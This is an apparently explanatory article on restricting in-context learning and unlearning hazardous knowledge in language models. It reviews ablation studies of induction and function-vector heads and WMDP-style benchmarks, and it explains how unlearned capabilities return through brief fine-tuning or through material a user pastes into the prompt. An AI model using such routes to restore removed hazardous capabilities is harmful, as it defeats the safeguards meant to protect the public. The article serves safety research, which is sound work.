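# Can general-purpose learning circuits in AI models be restricted without destroying capability?

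## What would it mean to restrict a general learning mechanism?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes which word is likely to come next, and by repeating that step it produces answers, translations and computer code. It can also learn a new task from a few examples in the user's prompt, without further training. A schoolteacher can use this ability to sort essays by theme, and someone who intends harm can use the same machinery inside the model to work on a laboratory protocol.

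AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether a developer can restrict such machinery, or the dangerous knowledge it works on, and still have a useful model. This is several questions, because "restrict" can mean different things.

### Learning from training and learning from a prompt

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, and the output gives a probability for every possible next token. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, at the word "it", a head might fetch information about the noun that "it" refers to, two sentences back. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, an older type of neural network)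 then process each position separately. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces the lookup of facts to particular MLP layers.

What a head or an MLP layer computes depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them and 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads.

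Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a training step. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. After that, the weights normally don't change. The user supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model continues it.

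Yet something that looks a lot like learning still happens at this stage. Take this prompt:

```
maple -> blick
trout -> dorp
oak -> blick
salmon ->
```

A model that continues with "dorp" has learned from the prompt that one nonsense word labels trees and the other labels fish. Its weights haven't changed, and the labels don't carry over to a new session. Learning a task or a fact from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied it systematically in GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their "few-shot" prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, whereas fine-tuning typically takes thousands. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples in the prompt.

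How much of this counts as learning is debatable. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, distinguish task learning, where the model acquires a new skill from the examples, from task retrieval, where the examples activate a skill acquired in pretraining. The prompt above involves some of each, since the labels are new but the model had to know beforehand that a salmon is a fish. After a large set of experiments, de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, concluded that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense, but that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrict a model. If examples often work by activating a stored skill, then deleting that skill should make the examples less effective, though experiments would have to show by how much.

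### Four things a developer might restrict

Suppose a developer worries that a model could help someone enhance a dangerous virus. There are at least four things to go after.

One option is to restrict the learning mechanism itself. The developer could look for the attention heads that let the model pick up tasks from a prompt and switch them off. These include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The model might then be unable to learn from a pasted virology protocol, but presumably it would also be unable to learn from a pasted tax form.

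The developer could instead leave the mechanism alone and remove the virology knowledge that the model stored in its weights during pretraining. The model would then fail a question asked on its own, but it might still answer one that came with the missing facts. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tiger. Even if a developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs those for house cats and zebras. A user can then restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. Deleting "striped" as well would prevent this, but it would also damage the model's understanding of zebras.

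A narrower aim is to block the mechanism's use on one subject. The model would still learn from the tax form as well as before, but not from the virology protocol. I suspect many people picture this when they talk about removing a dangerous capability, but neither of the interventions above achieves it. It is also awkward to do, because the model or some system around it has to recognise the subject in order to stop learning from it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note the same difficulty with copyright in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, where a filter that catches pictures of Spiderman needs information about Spiderman.

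Lastly, the developer could leave the whole model intact and restrict users' access to it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, suggest a mixture, giving everyday users a model without the hazardous knowledge and approved virologists and security professionals the unrestricted one. Restricting access works only while the developer alone holds the weights. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of open-weight models.

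People often treat evidence about one of these targets as evidence about another. For example, if a model answers fewer virology questions after some treatment, that is evidence about its stored knowledge, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a virology textbook in the prompt.

It is hard to delete only the dangerous part of what a model learns because much of the material is dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. Li and colleagues class AI as a whole as dual-use, alongside gene editing and nuclear energy, and ethicists of the life sciences were debating a "dual-use dilemma" well before language models existed. Even elementary knowledge can be dual-use. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and nobody wants a model without high-school chemistry. Barez and colleagues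 distinguish knowledge, such as a fact or a pattern, which tends to be fairly local, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge combine and are therefore spread more widely through the parameters. A harmful capability can arise from pieces that are each harmless, and then there is no dangerous piece to delete.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. The developer usually specifies the job with two bodies of text. The forget set is the material that the model should lose, and the retain set is material on which it should stay as good as before. A common approach trains on both at once and minimises a sum of the form

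L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is large as long as the model still processes the forget set in the old way, L_retain grows as its processing of the retain set drifts, and α sets how heavily that drift counts. The choice of sets matters more than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set for biosecurity. For the retain set they collected ordinary biology texts and then ended up using general text from Wikipedia, because their method did better when the two sets were clearly different in content. Their training signal thus contained little to mark where dangerous biology stops and ordinary biology begins.

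The strictest standard comes from privacy law, where a person may demand that a company delete their data. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and F the forget set, exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as A(D without F), the model that would have resulted had the company never used F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Retraining from scratch without F meets this standard, but often takes a prohibitive amount of compute for large models. Approximate unlearning, also called inexact unlearning, produces a result close to this with less compute. Many language model methods called unlearning guarantee neither result and only make the unwanted output less likely.

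Exact unlearning would not solve the safety problem even if it were practical. It removes the influence of the deleted data, but the worry is about information, and a model can often work out from the remaining data what the deleted data contained. Bogen and colleagues dislike the term "exact unlearning" for this reason and speak of "structural removal" instead. The tiger example has the same consequence, since Shumailov and colleagues stress that their argument holds even for a model that never saw the forbidden material.

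### What WMDP and MMLU measure

Two multiple-choice tests turn up in nearly all the experiments in this field. Both offer four options per question, so guessing yields about 25%.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) uses 3,668 questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). Because the benchmark is public, Li and colleagues had experts write questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything sensitive. One biology question, for example, concerns the difficulties of building a genetic system for large viruses. To check that the proxy works, they withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

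A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to be of much help with a weapon. A high score does not establish that the model could help, since it may be unable to put the facts together in the right order, as Li and colleagues themselves say. The test also largely leaves out in-context learning. Bogen and colleagues object that the format excludes cases where a user supplies the missing information and asks the model to reason about it.

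Unlearning researchers use Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) to measure general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. The tester puts up to five solved examples before each question and takes the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. The absolute score matters little in unlearning research. Researchers compare the same model's scores before and after unlearning, and a fall means collateral damage.

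An unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a model's learning mechanism has survived. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining, so a model that had lost most of its in-context learning could in principle still do well. It could rely on answers stored in its weights and use the examples in the prompt for little more than the format.

The other problem is that an overall MMLU score averages 57 subjects, while collateral damage should be worst in the few subjects closest to the forbidden one. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. Virology is also the subject that MMLU measures least reliably. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check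 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty, compared with 57% in virology. Leading models of the time scored around 60% on the virology sample and around 90% once the faulty questions were removed.

### Selectivity and durability

An intervention on a model has to be selective, meaning that useful ability survives, and durable, meaning that the removed ability is hard to restore. Barez and colleagues list much the same two requirements as "locality" and "robustness to relearning".

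An invented example shows how much they can differ. A developer has a model that scores 70% on a four-option hazard test and 65% on a four-option general test, and tries two interventions. An outsider then fine-tunes each resulting model for 100 steps on publicly available papers about the forbidden subject.

| | Hazard test | General test | Hazard test after 100 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
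| Original model | 70% | 65% | (not needed) |
| Intervention A | 27% | 64% | 66% |
| Intervention B | 26% | 41% | 29% |

Guessing would score 25% on the hazard test, and the original model scored 45 points above that. Intervention A leaves 2 of those points, which removes about 96% of the measured knowledge, and lowers the general test score by only one point out of 40. This is excellent selectivity, but after the fine-tuning the model is back to 41 of its 45 points.

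The fair comparison for the treated model's relearning speed is a model that never saw the subject. Suppose that model needs 10,000 steps on the same papers to reach 66%. The treated model got there in 100 steps, which strongly suggests that most of the knowledge was still in its weights and that Intervention A had only cut off the usual way of reaching it. Intervention A is therefore selective but not durable. Intervention B holds up against the same 100 steps, but it destroyed 24 of the 40 points of general ability, so few people would want to use the resulting model.

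The example is more realistic than it looks. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. How much this matters depends on who can fine-tune the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but the risk is lower for a company that keeps its weights private and sells no fine-tuning service. Unwanted behaviour can also return without fine-tuning. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says an unlearned model should ideally not show the unwanted behaviour when someone tries to extract the knowledge, or in novel situations such as a question in a foreign language.

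The easiest way to restore the lost capability may be through the prompt. Suppose someone pastes two pages of a textbook before each question, and the model from intervention A scores 66% without fine-tuning. This result doesn't count against the intervention if the developer only wanted to remove the knowledge from the weights, but if the aim was a model that cannot work on the subject, the intervention has failed, because a user can get around it by adding two pages of text.

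## Which circuits do in-context learning, and what breaks when they are removed?

A developer who wanted to switch off in-context learning would first have to find the parts of the model that carry it out. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's components compute, have two main candidates, induction heads and function-vector heads. Each works as part of a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers can locate both kinds of head with simple tests and switch them off, so there is direct evidence of what a model loses without them.

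### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a model reads these five tokens and has to predict the sixth:

```
position:   1      2      3      4     5
token:      Vell   Orrin  waved  .     Vell
```

"Vell Orrin" is an invented name, so the model can't have memorised it in pretraining. Two attention heads in different layers can still predict "Orrin" after "Vell".

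The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which copies information about each token into the next position. The list of numbers at position 2 then represents both the token "Orrin" and the fact that "Vell" came just before it.

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, the head compares the current token, "Vell", with the information each earlier position holds about the token before it. This step, called prefix matching, picks out position 2, where the preceding token was "Vell". Position 1 holds "Vell" itself but doesn't match, because nothing came before it.

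In the last step, the induction head copies the identity of the token at position 2 to position 5 and raises that token's score, so the model predicts "Orrin".

An induction head needs the output of an earlier head, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't have one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that when models with two or more layers are trained, in-context learning improves sharply at about the time induction heads form. One-layer models showed no such improvement until the researchers altered their design so that each head could mix information from neighbouring tokens, which does the previous-token head's job.

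The rule works for any pair of tokens, and some heads apply a looser version that matches on meaning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that could sort word pairs. The prompt had lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number encoded whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines.

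Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring how much of each head's attention goes to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Scores range from 0 to 1. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, score 0.3 or higher, and that the highest scores reach 0.98.

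### How function-vector heads differ

Literal copying can't explain everything that models do with examples. Take the prompt "hot -> cold, tall -> short, fast ->". The word "fast" hasn't occurred before, and the answer, "slow", isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to give the opposite, and then do that for a new word.

A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples show. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find such heads by a transplant. They run the model on many prompts for a task, say opposites, and average each head's output. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot -> short, tall -> cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task properly, and replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The head's score is

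S = P(correct answer, with the transplant) − P(correct answer, without it)

averaged over prompts and tasks. If the model gives "slow" a probability of 10% after the shuffled examples and 25% once the head's average output is in place, that head scores 0.15 on this prompt.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the outputs of the best-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt added these vectors to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers. In most of their 12 models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling the answers. The vector seems to identify the task for the rest of the model to perform.

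Function-vector heads tend to sit slightly deeper in the model than induction heads and form later. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector behavior. The two kinds are still related, since function-vector heads usually score higher on induction than at least 90% of all heads, and many start out as induction heads and change during training. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

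They suspect that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more sophisticated function-vector heads. If so, preventing induction heads from forming might also prevent function-vector heads, but they leave that experiment to future work.

### How to switch a head off

At each position, every head in a layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers read. If x is this list before the heads act, x′ the list afterwards and o_h the output of head h, then

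x′ = x + m_1·o_1 + m_2·o_2 + … + m_H·o_H

where H is the number of heads in the layer and every m equals 1 in the intact model. Zeroing head k means setting m_k = 0. The head's output disappears from the sum and all the other weights stay as they were. Researchers call this ablation, and the comparison of interest is the model's performance before and after.

Zeroing o_k can make later layers malfunction for reasons unrelated to the information that head k carried, because those layers may never have received a residual stream with nothing from that head. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces o_k with its average over many texts. This keeps the head's typical contribution and removes whatever is specific to the current prompt. A good experiment also removes the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, because damaging any part of a model is likely to do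 some harm.

### What happens without induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. They subtracted the model's loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In their models, this difference settled at about 0.4, which means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position.

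When they removed induction heads from attention-only models with up to six layers, almost all of this gain disappeared. For small models with MLP layers, they called the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism only suggestive. They did no ablations on their larger models, where the case rested on correlation and on examples such as the word-sorting head.

Crosbie and Shutova used larger models and a more familiar test, whether the model answers correctly after seeing a few examples. They studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, a Chinese open-weight model with 2,304. In each model, they mean-ablated the 1% and then the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

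Some of their tasks were artificial, so that the model had to rely on the prompt. In the repetition task, it had to label four-letter sequences with the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", depending on whether they alternate, such as "P L P L", or are random. In the word-pair task, it had to learn from 20 examples which of four meaningless labels went with each combination of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the first task and 25% on the second.

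| Accuracy | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
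| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 20 examples | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

So about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads account for most of what it gains from examples in the repetition task. Having so few heads to remove looks promising for disabling in-context learning. The larger model held up better, and it still scored well above chance on repetition with 3% of its heads removed.

### Which kind of head matters more

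Yin and Steinhardt think that experiments like these overstate the role of induction heads. Because induction and function-vector scores are correlated, a list of the top induction heads can include some that also work as function-vector heads, and removing those might cause the damage. So they repeated the ablation, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

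They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing 1% to 20% of the heads and testing on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads under this rule hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot, and the gap grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

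The results also depended on the measure. On the 50th-versus-500th-token measure, induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with scale. Olsson and colleagues used this measure, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly counted correct answers, so the two groups were to some extent studying different abilities that both called in-context learning.

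Crosbie and Shutova counted correct answers, so the choice of measure can't explain their result. Another of their experiments partly addresses the objection about mixed heads. They left the heads in place but blocked the induction pattern itself, which is attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. With this block on 1% of its heads, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% on the repetition task, not much better than the 59.7% it scored with those heads removed. But in these prompts a label follows each colon, so the block kept these heads from attending to the labels, which function-vector heads presumably need too.

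Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova's artificial tasks use arbitrary labels that the model has to look up in the prompt, which calls for something like induction. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks include English–German translation and naming a person's occupation, where the examples mainly show which of its existing skills the model should use. Function vectors would plausibly matter more for those tasks. However, none of these experiments tests this explanation directly, and Yin and Steinhardt also include some more abstract tasks.

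More recent work supports this division of labour but suggests that the balance depends on how a model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of about 3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard transformer. The second was "grown" from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers. The third was "looped", running one block of layers twice on each pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the gain from the 50th to the 500th token. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one. They trained only one model of each kind at this size, so chance variation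 between training runs could account for some of these differences.

A developer therefore can't assume that a list of heads from one model will apply to another. On the evidence so far, disabling few-shot learning in a large model would require removing at least the function-vector heads, and probably the induction heads too.

### Why single ablations mislead

The simplest way to measure a head's importance is to remove it alone and see what changes. The result can be misleading because heads add their outputs together and can compensate for one another.

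Suppose that a model chooses between two labels, and that without heads A and B the wrong label would be ahead by 3 points. Each head adds 4 points to the right label, so in the intact model the right label wins by 5. If only one head is removed, the right label still wins by 1. Accuracy doesn't change, so each head looks useless when tested alone, but removing both makes the model choose the wrong label.

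In a model without MLP layers, the final scores are, apart from a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from the heads and the current token, so attributing the result to individual heads nearly works. MLP layers make this harder. Olsson and colleagues point out that an MLP layer might draw on two heads but function reasonably well with either one, in which case ablating one head understates its importance. Ablation can also overstate a head's importance, because removing the head can shift an MLP layer's usual input and break the layer, even if the head had no meaningful part in the task.

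*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) gives an example of the effects of redundancy. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others with short copying exercises mixed in, such as a random sequence followed by a copy of itself. Models of the same size had the same training compute. The exercises made induction activity appear in earlier layers at the two smaller sizes, but did not reliably improve few-shot performance at any size.

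They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. These small models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so this presumably meant removing one head per layer, or between 4% and 8% of the total. The changes below are relative to each intact model's average score on a set of simple few-shot tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying exercises: induction heads removed | With copying exercises: random heads removed |
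|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models with extra practice in copying depended less on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises trained several heads to do the same job, and that the spare ones persist as backups. This makes it harder to disable a mechanism by removing its most visible parts, since a high induction score doesn't show how much the model depends on that head. The smallest model also improved by 17% after losing random heads. Sabry and Belz attribute such gains to noise or a regularising effect, but a method whose control group can improve that much won't detect small effects.

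In the study by Kapl and colleagues, the growth procedure builds redundancy into the model by copying heads from the original four-layer model into later layers. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descend from two of the original heads.

The in-context learning score can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues found that in small attention-only models, removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. This happens because their score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. Suppose these losses are 3.0 and 2.6, which gives a score of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction, for example by completing common phrases, might raise the loss at the 50th token to 3.5. The loss at the 500th might rise only to 2.8, because some of the phrases have already occurred in the text and the model can copy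 them. The score would then increase to 0.7, even though the model has become worse at predicting both tokens.

The same subtraction can hide damage, because a removal that raises the loss equally at both positions leaves the difference unchanged. This probably explains why the token measure is so insensitive to function-vector heads. When Kapl and colleagues removed these heads, the extra loss levelled off after the early part of the text, so most of it would cancel out in the subtraction.

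### What else the model loses

Whether removing these heads is selective depends on what happens to everything other than in-context learning.

Kapl and colleagues have the most direct evidence on ordinary prediction. They mean-ablated 9% of the heads in each 3-billion-parameter model, about 51 of 576, and measured the loss at every position in 10,000 long web documents. Prediction got worse in all three models. Early in a document, after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position, and in the grown and looped models it eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads. The curves don't include a comparison with removing random heads, so they don't show how much of the damage would come from removing any 9% of the heads.

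It is also debatable whether worse prediction late in a document is a side effect or a loss of the same ability. Ordinary text is full of repetition. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens. As induction heads form during training, the model gets much better at predicting the last of the four, because the name has appeared before. A model without this ability would have trouble with any contract, court judgment or computer program that introduces a name and then keeps using it, and these uses are too common for a developer to give up.

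Removing induction heads did only mild damage on short tasks without examples. Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B on six standard language tasks of this kind. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.9 points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and removing 3% lowered it by at most 4.7 points. Two of the tasks are weak evidence of selectivity, because the intact model was already close to guessing on them and had almost no accuracy to lose. All six are also multiple-choice tasks with two options, very different from writing a program or summarising a report.

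None of these five studies reports how well a model does long-document retrieval or multi-step reasoning after the heads are removed. Retrieval seems most likely to suffer. In the usual test, the model has to find one sentence hidden in a very long text, and Crosbie and Shutova note that this closely resembles what an induction head does. They chose InternLM2-20B partly because it was good at this test, but they didn't repeat the test after the ablation.

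There is only weak evidence that induction heads help with reasoning. Kapl and colleagues' grown model, which relies more on induction heads than the standard model does, scored about 7 points higher on school mathematics problems with eight worked examples in the prompt. But growing a model changes many other things about it, so this doesn't show that the heads were responsible.

A proper test would remove enough heads of both kinds from one capable model to bring few-shot learning close to chance, then measure retrieval, reasoning, coding and general knowledge against a random-head control. It should also fine-tune the damaged model to see how quickly few-shot learning returns. The five studies were designed to explain in-context learning, and none tested whether the removal would last.

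### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

Lin and Lee's distinction between task retrieval and task learning matters here because the two respond differently to ablation.

Crosbie and Shutova ran several standard tasks twice, once with sensible labels and once with "Foo" and "Bar". With sensible labels, a model can often do the task just by recognising it. With nonsense labels, it may still know how to judge a film review, but it has to learn from the prompt which label means "positive". The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, before and after removing the top 1% of induction heads.

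| Task | Sensible labels | "Foo" and "Bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, positive or negative film review | 94.6% → 92.5% | 94.0% → 70.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, subjective or objective sentence | 74.7% → 60.7% | 69.8% → 49.7% |
| InternLM2-20B, hate speech or not | 82.6% → 81.6% | 82.5% → 68.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, does one sentence follow from another | 87.2% → 83.6% | 80.1% → 61.7% |

Removing induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on film reviews by 2 points when it could use an existing skill and by 23 when it had to learn the labels "Foo" and "Bar". InternLM2-20B's accuracy with the same labels fell only from 94.1% to 93.4%. Overall, though, removing induction heads harms learning a new mapping more than using an old skill. Function vectors seem more like a retrieval mechanism, since a single vector can make a model perform a task without any useful examples, but only if the skill is already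 in the weights.

Training affects whether a model learns from its prompt or relies on memory. Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers to label images of written characters, with eight labelled images in each prompt. When every character kept the same label throughout training, the models first learned to read the answer from the prompt, then gradually got worse at this as they memorised the labels. When the labels changed from prompt to prompt, memorising didn't help, and all the models reached nearly 100% by learning from the prompt. In-context learning can therefore fade without any circuits being removed if a model can do its training task from memory. A developer might try to exploit this, and others have tried training a model not to learn in context from chosen data. But language models constantly have to handle names, documents and instructions that they can't have memorised.

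If the model already knows a harmful task, removing attention heads offers little protection. It makes examples less useful, but a user can describe the task in an instruction instead, and performance without examples mostly survives. The developer would do better to target the stored skill. If the task is new to the model, switching off heads might prevent the model from learning it from examples, while deleting stored knowledge won't. But an induction head applies the same rule whatever the tokens are about, so switching it off would also stop the model from learning harmless tasks this way.

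Someone who pastes a laboratory protocol into the prompt may want the model to use facts from the text, which doesn't require learning from examples. The closest measurement is BoolQ, a test in which the model reads a short passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Without examples, Llama-3-8B answered 77.8% of the questions correctly when intact, 76.7% without the top 1% of its induction heads and 75.7% without the top 3%. Removing a random 1% of heads lowered the score more, to 71.9%. Some BoolQ questions can be answered from general knowledge, so this isn't a clean test of reading. But it suggests that a developer could remove enough induction heads to ruin some kinds of few-shot learning without stopping the model from using information in a pasted text.

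## Is in-context learning dual-use by nature?

An induction head completes an invented surname and the name of a pathogen by the same rule. This suggests that a developer can't keep the useful half of in-context learning and drop the harmful half. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The circuits that learn from a prompt match and copy patterns whatever the text is about.
2. So a model that can learn a harmless task from its prompt can learn a harmful one too, provided the prompt supplies whatever the model lacks.
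3. People who want to misuse the model can supply it.
4. The knowledge that the model keeps for harmless purposes is enough to put the supplied material to use.
5. Therefore any model with useful in-context learning has harmful uses, and deleting dangerous knowledge from its weights won't remove them.

Shumailov and colleagues defend most of this, and they put the weight on premise 4.

### The tiger and the zebra

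They divide knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which are concepts built from axioms. Their tiger example has six axioms and three theorems:

```
cat   = ears + eyes + tail
tiger = cat + big + striped
zebra = big + striped + gallops
```

This is why a user can restore a model's deleted concept of a tiger by describing a big striped cat. Deleting "cat" as well doesn't help much, because the user can rebuild it from ears, eyes and a tail. The developer then has to delete an axiom, but every axiom whose removal would block "tiger" is also part of "cat" or "zebra".

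Their more realistic example is a request for a bomb. If the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, the model can't respond because it hasn't learned what the word means. But a user can describe a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model may still have learned enough chemistry to work out the rest.

In symbols, let M be the original model, X the forbidden material and M̂ the model after unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues claim that

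M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

so that, with a suitable prompt, the unlearned model handles X about as well as the original did. They call this "ununlearning". Exact unlearning doesn't escape it, since even a model that never saw the forbidden data can learn about tigers from the user's sentence.

The paper contains no experiments and describes its definitions as informal. It also acknowledges that models can't perfectly solve every task from a description alone. It therefore leaves open how often the relation holds for real models and subjects.

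### What the prompt has to contain

The relation only requires that some suitable prompt exists, which is almost trivial to meet because a prompt can contain the answer. If a user pastes in a complete protocol and the model repeats it, the relation holds, but the user has gained nothing. The safety risk depends on how much the user must already know to write the prompt. The tiger example is easy for an attacker because it takes only one short sentence from someone who knows what a tiger is.

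*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models learn from texts they are given. Experts prepared 500 texts with information largely absent from pretraining data, such as the legal system of an invented country, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the text, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reported a highest score of 27.6% in September 2026. Supplying the text therefore helps a great deal, but even the best models still fail about three quarters of the tasks.

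The scoring is strict, though. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results by type of criterion for CL-bench Life, a related test built on chat logs, fitness records and other everyday material. Four recent models solved only 14.6% of the tasks, but they met 81% of the criteria that the user's request largely spelled out and 67% of the rest. In one task, a user who had said they weren't comfortable with chess notation asked which moves they should have played, and all four models answered in chess notation. An attacker could tolerate that kind of failure more easily than a wrong quantity in a laboratory protocol.

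Premise 3 also depends on whether the material is available. CL-bench used experts who spent about 20 hours on each text with its tasks and criteria, and made sure that nothing necessary was missing. An attacker would need a similarly complete text, which is easy to get if a textbook covers the subject and much harder if the crucial steps are unpublished.

Models are also getting better at this. The AllSpark Team trained a model with 35 billion parameters on about 10,000 machine-written questions about documents whose names and numbers had been altered, so that the answers had to come from the text. The model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, while its scores on tests of stored knowledge hardly changed. Evidently, a model can get better at using supplied material without knowing more. As models improve in this way, deleting knowledge from their weights offers less protection.

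*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) contains one apparent counterexample to the relation. A small model, Yi-6B, scored 78.9 on the forget set before unlearning and 0 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen text. Adding five examples from the forget set to the prompt raised the score only to 0.01. But these examples presumably didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the prompt didn't supply the missing information. Gradient ascent can also damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, and a badly damaged model may not be able to learn much from any prompt.

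### Whether the remaining knowledge is enough

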